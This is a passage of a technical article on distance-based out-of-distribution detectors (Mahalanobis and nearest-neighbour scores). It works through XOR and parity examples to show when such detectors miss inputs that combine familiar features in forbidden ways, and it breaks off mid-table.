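# Distance-based out-of-distribution detection on inputs governed by feature interactions

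## What distance-based detectors measure and what makes an input rule-structured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the data a machine-learning system learned from. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without a detector it will name a dish. One large family of detectors, based on distance, turns each input into a list of numbers and flags the input when its list is far from those computed for the training data.

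Some faulty inputs fit this scheme badly. One example comes from photographs of electrical splicing connectors, small clamps that join wires. Under the rules in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a correct picture shows two connectors of the same type with one cable between them, and the cable's colour depends on the number of ports in each connector: yellow for two, blue for three and red for five. A picture of a blue cable between two 2-port connectors is therefore faulty, even though blue cables and 2-port connectors are both common in correct pictures. Research on industrial inspection calls such faults logical anomalies, and *EfficientAD* (2024) describes them as "invalid combinations of normal local features". They raise the question of whether a distance-based detector misses these faults and, more generally, other inputs whose category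 depends on how individually familiar features combine.

### Embeddings, near and far, and the two metrics

Most modern detectors do not compare raw pixels. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the vector of numbers at a late layer, usually the last one before the class scores, is the input's embedding. A small image classifier might use 512 numbers. Training tends to gather the embeddings of one class together and to push the classes apart, so two inputs end up close when they agree in the respects that mattered for the labels, which need not include every combination of features in the input. (Many papers call the coordinates of an embedding "features". Those are a different thing from features of the input, such as a cable's colour.)

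Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift away from that distribution. In a semantic shift, new categories appear, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane. In a covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, as when sketches replace photographs. Most work on OOD detection is about semantic shift. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) uses the same distinction to grade difficulty. Near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their categories, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. The successor suite, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), uses CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100 comes from the same source but has a hundred other classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* also notes that most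 OOD sets in the literature are far-OOD.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) replace these judgements with measurements. They embed each dataset with CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, and sort the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data. The mismatched cable would presumably be near on any such scale, since the background, camera and objects are all the same. But "near" on this scale is also a distance between embeddings, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that CLIP may be less faithful for industrial defects.

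A detector gives each input a score and uses a threshold to decide which inputs to flag. The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so it falsely flags the other 5% by construction. Setting it requires no OOD examples. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold. If 300 of 1,000 OOD images pass, FPR95 is 30%. The name, short for "false positive rate", confuses newcomers because the convention treats ID as the positive class, which makes an accepted OOD input a false positive.

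AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without a fixed threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly drawn OOD input as more anomalous than a randomly drawn ID input. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones.

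### The two standard scores

The Mahalanobis score for neural networks goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of input $x$. The method first computes the mean embedding $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and then a single covariance matrix for all classes together, which records how far embeddings spread around their own class mean and which coordinates vary together:

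$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ the class of example $i$. The score of a new input is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean, in units of that spread:

$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance matrix makes a step count for more in directions where the training data vary less. Suppose embeddings have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, and vary independently on the two. A point two units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while a point two units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

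If each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, this score tracks the log of the probability density at the new point. Lee and colleagues motivate the Gaussian assumption by showing that such clouds would produce a classifier with the softmax form that networks use. This makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it, because other distributions lead to the same form.

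Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption after a statistical test rejected it for their networks' embeddings. Their method divides every embedding by its length, so that only its direction counts, and stores the results for the whole training set. For a new input with normalised embedding $z^*$ it sorts the stored vectors by distance and reads off the $k$-th:

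$$r_k(z^*)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert_2}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the raw embedding and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector. The detector flags the input when $r_k$ exceeds the threshold. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. With $k$ this large, a few stray training images cannot make a strange input look normal.

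Both scores assume, as Sun and colleagues put it, that OOD samples lie "relatively far away" from the ID data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that distance from the training embeddings and membership of the training distribution are different properties, so a detector that measures the first isn't guaranteed to identify the second. In one demonstration, they trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the OOD class. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The overlap arose because training didn't require the network to separate dogs from cats, not because of how features combined. With parity-like rules, the assumption can fail even in the raw input, before a network has discarded any information.

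### How well the methods do on ordinary benchmarks

Both papers reported strong results for their time. Using the same CIFAR-10 network for both scores, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 over five OOD sets of 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Training with a different loss, which pulls images of the same class together more directly, lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set, the same combination still had an FPR95 of 38.8%.

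On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the order of the two scores reverses. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) averaged FPR95 over 44 networks and five OOD sets and found 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 42.5% for Mahalanobis, and 52.7% for the baseline of using the classifier's top probability. They found that the Mahalanobis score did much worse on some networks because the lengths of their embeddings varied far more than expected under the Gaussian model, and inputs with short embeddings got normal-looking scores whether or not they were out of distribution. Dividing each embedding by its length first, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbours, lowered the Mahalanobis average to 34.9%, the lowest of any method compared.

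That variant was still at or near the top in September 2026, when *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. Its OOD set consists of 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside the thousand classes. A Mahalanobis-type score had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks, though its lead over the runner-up was small. For the network EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 16.9% of the OOD images in NINCO, an earlier hand-cleaned set, but 65.0% of those in the new set. The best AUROC for that network on the new set was 84.2%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a respectable value can hide a high error rate at a particular threshold.

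The ranking of detectors also depends on the underlying network. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, normalised Mahalanobis was rarely in the leading group on CIFAR-sized problems, but on ImageNet it ranked first more often than any other detector. There is less evidence for data other than images, and it is less encouraging. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, covers 264 settings. Distance methods were the strongest of its four detector families, but the best distance method in each setting averaged an AUROC of only 0.553.

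Distance-based detection is often the best method available, so a weakness in it would matter. However, the image benchmarks provide little evidence about cases like the blue cable. Their OOD pictures show objects from new categories, so scores on them do not measure whether a detector would notice familiar objects in a forbidden pairing.

### XOR, parity and rule-structured inputs

The simplest category that depends on a combination is exclusive-or (XOR). It takes two bits and is 1 (true) when exactly one of them is 1.

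| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first column of the table alone does not predict the answer. When the first bit is 0, the answer is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, and the same holds when it is 1. Parity extends the idea to any number of bits and asks whether the number of 1s is odd. For bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is the remainder of $x_1+\dots+x_n$ after division by 2, so 1011 has parity 1 and 1010 has parity 0. Flipping any one bit always flips the parity. If all strings are equally likely, someone who knows every bit but one still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity correctly.

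The cable rule has this form when there are only two connector types and two colours. The first bit is 0 for 2-port connectors and 1 for 3-port connectors, and the second is 0 for yellow and 1 for blue. The picture is faulty exactly when the XOR of the bits is 1. An input is rule-structured when its category, or whether it is normal, depends on a combination of features and cannot be determined from any one of them. In most real rules, unlike parity, single features carry some of the information and the combination carries the rest.

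Research on tabular data has long made a similar distinction. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) contrasts proximity-based anomaly detection, which flags isolated points or sparse regions, with dependency-based detection, which models the relationships between variables and flags records that violate them.

### Three failures that discussions often merge

A held-out combination consists of familiar feature values that never occurred together in training. If a network is trained on pictures of red circles, red squares and blue circles, a blue square is a held-out combination. It is OOD by definition, but it is less clear that a detector should flag it, because the network may label it correctly. Yang and colleagues mention a broader definition, on which a detector should catch inputs to which a model cannot, or should not, generalise. On that definition, a detector need not flag a blue square that the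 network labels correctly. An experiment on held-out combinations must therefore define success in advance.

A rule violation breaks a constraint that every training input obeyed. Suppose the training data are strings of eight bits whose last bit is a check bit, set so that the number of 1s is always even. The string 10110010 is legal, but flipping its last bit gives 10110011, which has five 1s and is a violation. Of the 256 possible strings, 128 are legal, and a training set might contain 100 of them, leaving 28 held out. A detector that memorised the training strings and flagged everything else would catch all 128 violations but would also raise a false alarm on each of the 28 held-out strings. Telling the two groups apart requires some information about the rule, since neither group appears in the training data.

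A nearby error can occur on an in-distribution (ID) input. Suppose a network learns to classify eight-bit strings by parity from a random half of all 256 strings. It has seen 01100000, which is even, and it wrongly labels the unseen neighbour 01100001 as even too. The new string comes from the same source as the training strings, so only the prediction is wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier treat this problem separately from OOD detection. They measure it by ranking correct against incorrect predictions on ID data, and their OOD tests compare OOD inputs only with ID inputs that the classifier got right.

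A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that counts the 1s and flags odd totals catches every violation of the check-bit rule and lets all 28 unseen legal strings through. It can't identify the parity classifier's mistakes, because the classifier gives both correct and incorrect answers on odd and even strings alike. A detector that flags low classifier confidence might catch some of those mistakes but miss the violations. Finding mistakes and detecting OOD data favour different scores even on ordinary images. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at finding its mistakes, while on convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the OOD data moved further from the training data.

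## Why distance can miss XOR and parity: worked examples

These examples use only a few bits, so every distance can be calculated by hand. The bits themselves are the embedding, so no network has discarded anything and any failure comes from the distance itself. The nearest-neighbour examples use plain Euclidean distance. Dividing each vector by its norm, as Sun and colleagues do, would not change any ranking if the bits were written as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, because all strings of *n* bits would then have the same norm.

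### Two bits: an empty centre and a missing corner

Suppose a classifier learns XOR from all four corners of the unit square. One class contains (0,0) and (1,1), the other contains (0,1) and (1,0), and both have the mean (0.5, 0.5). Each corner differs from that mean by 0.5 in each coordinate. The products of the deviations cancel across the four corners, which leaves a shared covariance matrix with 0.25 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Every corner therefore has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.25/0.25 + 0.25/0.25 = 2. The centre of the square has a distance of 0, so the detector ranks it as the most in-distribution point in the plane, even though there is no training data there.

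The nearest-neighbour score detects the centre of the unit square, because the centre lies 0.71 from every corner, while each training point lies 0 from itself. The Gaussian summary misses it, because when a class consists of two opposite corners, the class mean is the centre. But the centre isn't a new combination of familiar values, since 0.5 is itself a new value. To test combinations, the unfamiliar input has to be a corner.

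So train on 00, 01 and 10, hold out 11, and fit one Gaussian to the three seen corners:

$$\hat\mu=\begin{pmatrix}1/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\3&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The held-out corner, 11, deviates from the mean by 2/3 in both coordinates, so its squared distance is 6·(4/9) + 6·(4/9) + 2·3·(4/9) = 8. Each seen corner has a squared distance of 2, so the detector easily catches the held-out combination. Part of this gap arises because 1s are rarer than 0s in this training set. If the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix were set to zero, the squared distance would be 4 for 11 and at most 2.5 for the seen corners. The rest of the gap comes from the negative correlation between the bits.

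Under the cable rule, the legal corners are 00 and 11, so each bit is 0 half the time and neither bit alone reveals a violation. The two bits are, however, perfectly correlated. Adding measurement noise with variance 0.01 to each coordinate makes the covariance matrix invertible. The variance is then 0.51 along the diagonal that joins 00 and 11, and 0.01 across it. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 0.5/0.51, or about 1, for the legal corner 00, and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for the forbidden corner 01. An XOR constraint on two features is a correlation, which the covariance matrix captures, so a Mahalanobis detector would easily catch the blue cable between 2-port connectors if its embedding recorded connector type and cable colour as two clean coordinates.

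Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a similar test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated control tasks where an input is mostly a list of readings such as positions and velocities. Their "correlation break" shuffles the values of some readings over time, each separately. The shuffled readings keep their own distributions but lose their relation to the others. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.60 on a lunar lander, and between 0.79 and 0.91 on three walking robots and a video game. CUSUM, a detector that accumulates deviations in each reading separately, scored below 0.5 on all five tasks.

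The covariance matrix helps only when the disturbance breaks a correlation within a single input. When Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier, the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.50 on the lander and 0.48 on the video game, because a delayed observation is a real past state with all its internal correlations intact.

### Three bits: a rule that leaves no trace in any pair

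Now let the normal data be the even-parity corners of a three-bit cube: 000, 011, 101 and 110. The other four corners are violations. Each bit is 1 in half of the normal strings, and each pair of bits takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each. The means are therefore 0.5, the variances 0.25 and the covariances 0. Every corner, normal or not, has a squared distance of 3 × 0.25/0.25 = 3. The detector can't rank any corner above another, and since ties count half, its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true for even parity on *n* bits when *n* is at least 3, because every pair of bits is still balanced and every string has a squared distance of *n*.

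A more sensitive measure of association between pairs would not help. Medina-Mardones, Rosas and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* with two fair coins and a third variable equal to their XOR. They use mutual information, which measures any dependence between two variables, including the non-linear kind that correlation misses. It equals the sum of the two variables' separate entropies (their uncertainty in bits) minus their joint entropy. Here each variable has one bit of entropy and each pair has two, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for all three pairs, as it would be for three independent coins. But the three variables are dependent, since their separate entropies add up to three bits and their joint entropy is only two. The one-bit difference comes from the XOR rule, which can be detected only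 by considering all three variables together.

The nearest-neighbour score can do better because it keeps the individual training points rather than only their means and covariances. With all four legal corners stored, legal inputs are at distance 0 and violations at distance 1, so a detector that uses only the closest point separates them perfectly. Larger values of *k* need more data. Suppose the training set holds 20 copies of each legal corner and *k* is 50, the value that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. A legal input has 20 stored points at distance 0 and the other 60 at √2, so its 50th neighbour is √2 away. A violation has 60 stored points at distance 1, so its 50th neighbour is only 1 away. The detector therefore scores legal inputs as more anomalous than violations.

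### The parity-distance identity

The reversal follows from a general fact about parity. The Hamming distance *d*(*p*, *q*) between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. Let *y*(*x*) be +1 if *x* has an even number of 1s and −1 if it has an odd number. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, calls the following the parity-distance identity:

$$y(q)=y(p)\cdot(-1)^{d(p,q)}$$

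We can prove this by starting from *p* and flipping the bits where it differs from *q*, one at a time. Each flip adds or removes a single 1, so it multiplies *y* by −1. After *d*(*p*, *q*) flips, the string is *q* and *y* has changed sign *d*(*p*, *q*) times.

On strings of 0s and 1s, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the Hamming distance. If all training strings are legal under even parity, a legal test string differs from each of them in an even number of bits, and a violation differs in an odd number. An unseen legal string is therefore at least two bits from every training string, while a violation can be one bit away. Giving each bit a learned vector and joining the vectors end to end does not change this. Gray shows that if every position uses the same pair of vectors, up to a fixed offset, the squared distance between two embedded strings is the Hamming distance times a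 constant.

Of the sixteen four-bit strings, the eight with an even number of 1s are legal. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector stores all of these except 1111. The stored strings closest to 1111, such as 0011, differ from it in two bits, so its nearest-neighbour distance is √2. Each of the eight violations is one bit away from four legal strings, at most one of which is 1111, so every violation has a stored string at distance 1. The detector therefore scores 1111 as more anomalous than every violation, and any threshold that accepts 1111 accepts all eight violations too. Its AUROC on unseen inputs is 0. Adding the seven stored strings to the test set raises the AUROC to 7/8, or 0.875, which hides the detector's failure on the only unseen legal string.

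Whether detection works depends on *k*. With *k* = 5, the unseen string stays at √2 while every violation is at √3, so detection is perfect. With *k* = 7, the violations are still at √3 but the unseen string is at 2, so it is again farther away than the violations. Someone who has only the seven legal strings cannot tell from them that 5 is the right choice.

Averaging over the whole training set does not rescue the method either. Take a detector that estimates density by adding up *r*<sup>*d*</sup> over all training strings, where *r* lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant strings count less. If one legal string *p* is missing from the training set and *v* is a violation *d* bits away from it, the binomial theorem gives

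$$\text{density}(p)-\text{density}(v)=(1-r)^n-1+r^{d}\;\le\;(1-r)^n-(1-r)\;<\;0$$

for any *n* of 2 or more. The estimated density is lower at the missing legal string than at every violation. For four bits and *r* = ½, the unseen string gets 1.56 and the violations get 2.0 or 2.38.

The identity also explains nearby errors, where the input is in-distribution and only the predicted label is wrong. Gray considers a classifier that has seen the parity of every string except one. For three bits, the missing string has three neighbours one bit away with the opposite label, three at two bits with the same label, and one at three bits with the opposite label. A majority vote over the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 7 training strings comes out wrong every time. For *n* bits and weights *r*<sup>*d*</sup>, the total vote is

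$$\sum_{q\ne p} r^{\,d(p,q)}\,y(q)=y(p)\big[(1-r)^n-1\big]$$

which always has the wrong sign. These are results about prediction by similarity and not about neural networks in general, and a small transformer that Gray trained did recover the missing entry. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, mention a related oddity. A support vector machine, which classifies by weighted similarity to training points, can fit parity perfectly on its training data and learn something close to the opposite of parity on the test data. They add that this happens only for certain training-set sizes.

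### Twenty bits and a thousand examples

The training set in the four-bit example contained almost every legal string, but real training sets cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A 20-bit example is closer to this. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings, the 524,288 with even parity are legal. If 1,000 of these are drawn at random for training, how well does the single-nearest-neighbour score separate unseen legal strings from violations?

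Any string has $\binom{20}{d}$ strings at Hamming distance *d*, so an unseen legal string has 190 legal strings two bits away. The chance that one random training string is among them is 190/524,287, or about 0.00036, and the chance that none of the 1,000 is among them is (1 − 0.00036)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.696. So about 30% of unseen legal strings have a training string two bits away. Nearly all the others have one four bits away, where there are 4,845 legal strings. The same calculation applies to a violation, which has 20 legal strings at one bit, 1,140 at three and 15,504 at five.

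| Bits to the nearest training string | Unseen legal strings | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | – |
| 3 | – | 85.3% |
| 4 | 69.6% | – |
| 5 | – | 10.9% |

Ties are impossible, because one group has only even distances and the other only odd ones. A violation looks stranger than a legal string when it is at 3 and the legal string is at 2, or when it is at 5 and the legal string is at 2 or 4. Hence

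$$\text{AUROC}\approx 0.853\times0.304+0.109\times1.000\approx0.37$$

The usual threshold, set to accept 95% of unseen legal strings, works no better. It has to allow distances of up to four bits, so it also accepts 89% of the violations.

It would be a mistake to read 0.37 as a constant of the problem, or to conclude that nearest neighbours always invert parity. Repeating the calculation with other training sets gives this:

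| Training strings | AUROC on unseen strings |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 |
| 50,000 | 0.15 |

The result swings because typical nearest-neighbour distances shrink in steps of two bits, and these steps occur at different training-set sizes for legal inputs and violations. With 1,000 strings, the most common distance is 4 for legal inputs and 3 for violations. With 10,000, 97% of unseen legal inputs have a neighbour two bits away, while 68% of violations have none closer than three, so the detector appears to work moderately well. With 50,000, most violations have a neighbour one bit away, which is closer than any unseen legal string can be. The AUROC of 0.66 at 10,000 strings is therefore not evidence that the detector captures the parity rule, since adding 40,000 normal examples would ruin its performance. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC stays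 close to 0.5 throughout because the estimated covariances are close to zero apart from sampling error. Both methods miss the parity rule even though the data contain enough information to recover it exactly, using simple algebra on the same 1,000 strings.

### How irrelevant features swamp the rule

The strings so far contain only relevant bits, but embeddings of real inputs also encode lighting, background, phrasing and much else. Suppose we add 100 irrelevant coordinates to the 20 bits, each an independent standard normal variable. The difference between two inputs in each added coordinate is normal with variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over all 100 coordinates, the squared distance averages 200 with a standard deviation of √800, or about 28, while a flipped bit adds 1.

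The nearest stored string is then the one whose noise best matches the test string's. On average, it differs from the test string in more than nine of the twenty bits, barely fewer than the ten expected for a random string. The swings in the table above disappear, and the AUROC is near 0.5. For a single flip to equal one standard deviation of the noise, the embedding would have to place 0 and 1 about 5.3 units apart instead of 1.

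Irrelevant features also weaken the detections that worked. In a Mahalanobis score, each one adds 1 on average to every input's squared distance, with variance 2, so a hundred of them add 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Detection based on a strong correlation survives this noise, but detection based on a weak one mostly doesn't. The held-out corner 11 had a squared distance of 8, compared with 2 for the seen corners, and a normal approximation puts its AUROC at about 0.62 after the noise is added. The mismatched cable had a squared distance of 50, compared with 1 for matched cables, and its AUROC is still about 0.98.

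*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) describes the same difficulty for nearest neighbours in trained networks. It cites a result from the 1990s that, as the number of dimensions grows, the gap between the farthest and nearest points becomes negligible relative to the nearest distance. In the paper's example, 50,000 random points fill a 2,048-dimensional cube, and a smaller cube must be 99.58% as wide to hold ten of them on average. The proposed remedy trains the network to base each class score on only the coordinates that contribute most to that class. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, this lowered the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 47.2% to 31.3%. However, the OOD sets were ordinary image collections. The training also selects coordinates by their relevance to the class labels, so it could remove a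 rule that plays no part in the labels along with the noise.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to isolate the Mahalanobis score's version of this problem. They drew two classes from Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The class means were −1 and +1 in the first dimension and 0 in all others. The two OOD groups had means of −3 and +3 in the first dimension and were otherwise distributed the same way. They fitted the detector to 10,000 points per class and tested it on 100 points from each of the four groups.

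In this simulation, an OOD input is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the only informative dimension. That dimension alone would separate the groups perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all dimensions, had an AUROC of 83.13%. The informative dimension adds about 8² = 64 to the squared distance, while the difference between two inputs' squared distances has a standard deviation of about 66. With these values, a normal approximation predicts an AUROC of 0.83, which agrees with the simulation.

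The fix that Ren and colleagues proposed is the relative Mahalanobis score. It fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the squared distance to class *k* and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance under the overall Gaussian. The detector uses the smallest value over the classes. In a dimension where the classes do not differ, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian nearly coincide, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, this cancellation removed the effect of the 1,023 uninformative dimensions, and the AUROC rose to 100%.

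The gains on real data were smaller but often substantial. The AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0% for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, and from 75.5% to 92.0% for a pretrained language model detecting user requests of an unknown kind. After the language model was fine-tuned on the task, the plain score already reached 97.9%, and the relative score was slightly lower. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative features.

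To estimate how much irrelevant features hurt detection, Li and colleagues used the OOD data itself to choose which embedding directions to keep, information a detector would not normally have. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over four ImageNet networks. The best directions for one OOD set made detection of the others worse, so nobody could have picked them in advance. On vision transformers, the relative score improved detection negligibly or made it slightly worse.

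The relative score doesn't help with parity, because it cancels whatever the classes have in common. When a classifier learns XOR from all four corners, both class Gaussians are identical to the overall one, so the relative score is 0 everywhere. It is also 0 by definition when all the normal data form a single class, as in most industrial inspection. In that setting it would miss the held-out corner and the mismatched cable, which the plain score catches.

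### Conditions for failure and for success

A Mahalanobis detector can respond to a broken rule only if the rule affects the means or covariances of the embedding. Rules about two features usually do, but parity over three or more balanced bits does not. The detector must also be able to use that effect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that nearest-neighbour scores hardly differ between ID and OOD inputs when the separation lies in directions where the embeddings barely vary. The Mahalanobis score magnifies differences in such directions, but engineers often add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to keep its inverse stable. This step, known as shrinkage, caps the magnification. In the cable example, a constant of 0.1 lowers the violation's squared distance from 50 to 0.5/0.11, or about 4.5. The violation still stands out among clean bits, but it would no longer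 do so with a hundred irrelevant features.

A nearest-neighbour detector succeeds when the training set contains each legal combination at least *k* times and little else in the embedding varies. This is realistic for three connector types and three cable colours but infeasible for long parity rules, because each extra bit doubles the number of legal strings. Related bounds apply to similarity-based classifiers. Bengio and colleagues prove that a sum of equally wide Gaussians centred on the strings needs at least 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of them to compute the parity of *n* bits, which is 524,288 for twenty bits. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends the exponential requirement to every kernel that is unaffected by rotating the inputs.

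Hsu (2025) shows in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)·2<sup>*n*</sup> examples to guarantee an average squared error of ε on every parity rule over *n* bits. The bound is lower for shorter rules, falling to (1 − ε)·1,140 for rules that involve only three of twenty bits. These bounds concern wrong predictions rather than missed violations, but both occur because nearby strings have opposite labels.

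These examples assume that the embedding records each bit separately. Suppose a network adds a coordinate that equals 0 for even strings and *c* for odd ones. In the four-bit example, the unseen legal string stays at a squared distance of 2 from its nearest neighbour, while every violation moves from 1 to 1 + *c*². The nearest-neighbour ranking is therefore correct once *c* exceeds 1. The new coordinate barely varies in the training data, so with little shrinkage even a small *c* can give a violation a large Mahalanobis distance. The same distances that fail on raw bits would then work, provided that training leads the network to compute that coordinate.

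## Experiments on synthetic XOR data

No published experiment appears to have trained a network on XOR or parity and then scored a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector on its embeddings. Existing studies offer only indirect evidence. Some test distance detectors on data with other kinds of broken dependency, while others test whether networks label unseen XOR inputs correctly or whether their embeddings encode the XOR. Embeddings matter because, as Li and colleagues point out, a distance detector fails when the learned embedding does not separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

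### The closest existing tests

An early paper on OOD detection, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018), includes an experiment on XOR data. It gives a classifier a second output, a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's prediction and the correct answer, with weights *c* and 1 − *c*. Lowering *c* gives the network more of the answer but increases a penalty of −log *c*. On 500 noisy points from a two-dimensional XOR problem, confidence was low along the class boundaries, where the classes mixed, and high where there was only one class. The boundary regions contain training data, so the score identified ambiguous inputs, not unfamiliar ones. DeVries and Taylor did not hold out a feature combination or compute a distance score on this dataset, and their OOD tests used ordinary images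 and random noise.

*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detection on tabular data, comes closer. It includes "dependency anomalies", whose generator models how the columns of a table depend on one another and then samples each column independently to create the anomalies. Each value in an anomaly is ordinary by itself, but the combination may be unusual.

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) tested distance-based detectors on outliers of this kind. On fully real data, a weighted nearest-neighbour score and the isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can isolate, performed well. On outliers in the dependency structure, the isolation forest and the nearest-neighbour score with 100 neighbours did not do well overall. The best method was the local outlier factor with five neighbours, which compares the density around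 a point with the density around its neighbours, but it too did poorly with 100 neighbours. This agrees with the parity examples, where a large *k* could hide a violation that the closest point would reveal.

These results are still weak evidence about XOR. The data came from a vine copula, which builds a joint distribution from relations between pairs of variables, some of them conditional on other variables. Much of the broken structure may therefore be visible in pairs, whereas parity over three bits is not. The detectors also worked on the raw columns, so the results don't show what information a trained network would keep.

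### A transformer that recovers a hidden XOR entry

Distance-based detection would work on parity if the network computed parity as a coordinate of its embedding. Gray tested whether a network can learn such a coordinate when its training labels omit part of the rule.

The data came from a cellular automaton, a row of 101 cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule's table has eight entries, one for each three-bit pattern. Gray hid one entry by excluding from the training loss every position where its pattern occurs, so a small two-layer transformer never received the correct output for that pattern.

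The loss still carried indirect information about the hidden entry. The transformer predicted four steps in a row, using its predicted probabilities for each step as the input to the next. A wrong guess at a hidden position therefore caused errors in later predictions nearby, many of which counted towards the loss. Gray confirmed that this information is sufficient in principle by treating the hidden outputs as unknowns in a system of equations. Two steps always determined them, with about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns on average, while one step never did.

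Predictors based on similarity fail here because every one-bit neighbour of the hidden pattern has the opposite parity. Gray proves that decision trees fail too, although they don't measure distance. The leaf containing the hidden pattern covers all the patterns that agree with it on certain bits. If the leaf doesn't fix every bit, half of its patterns are even and half are odd, so removing the hidden pattern leaves a majority with the wrong parity. If the leaf fixes every bit, it contains no training example, and the tree predicts the overall majority, which is also wrong.

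Gray then applied the same predictors to the transformer's internal vectors. The table gives the predictors' percentage accuracy on the hidden pattern across six transformers, each of which had recovered the pattern with more than 95% accuracy.

| What the predictor receives | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| The three input bits | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings of all three cells, before the transformer layers | 0 | 0 |
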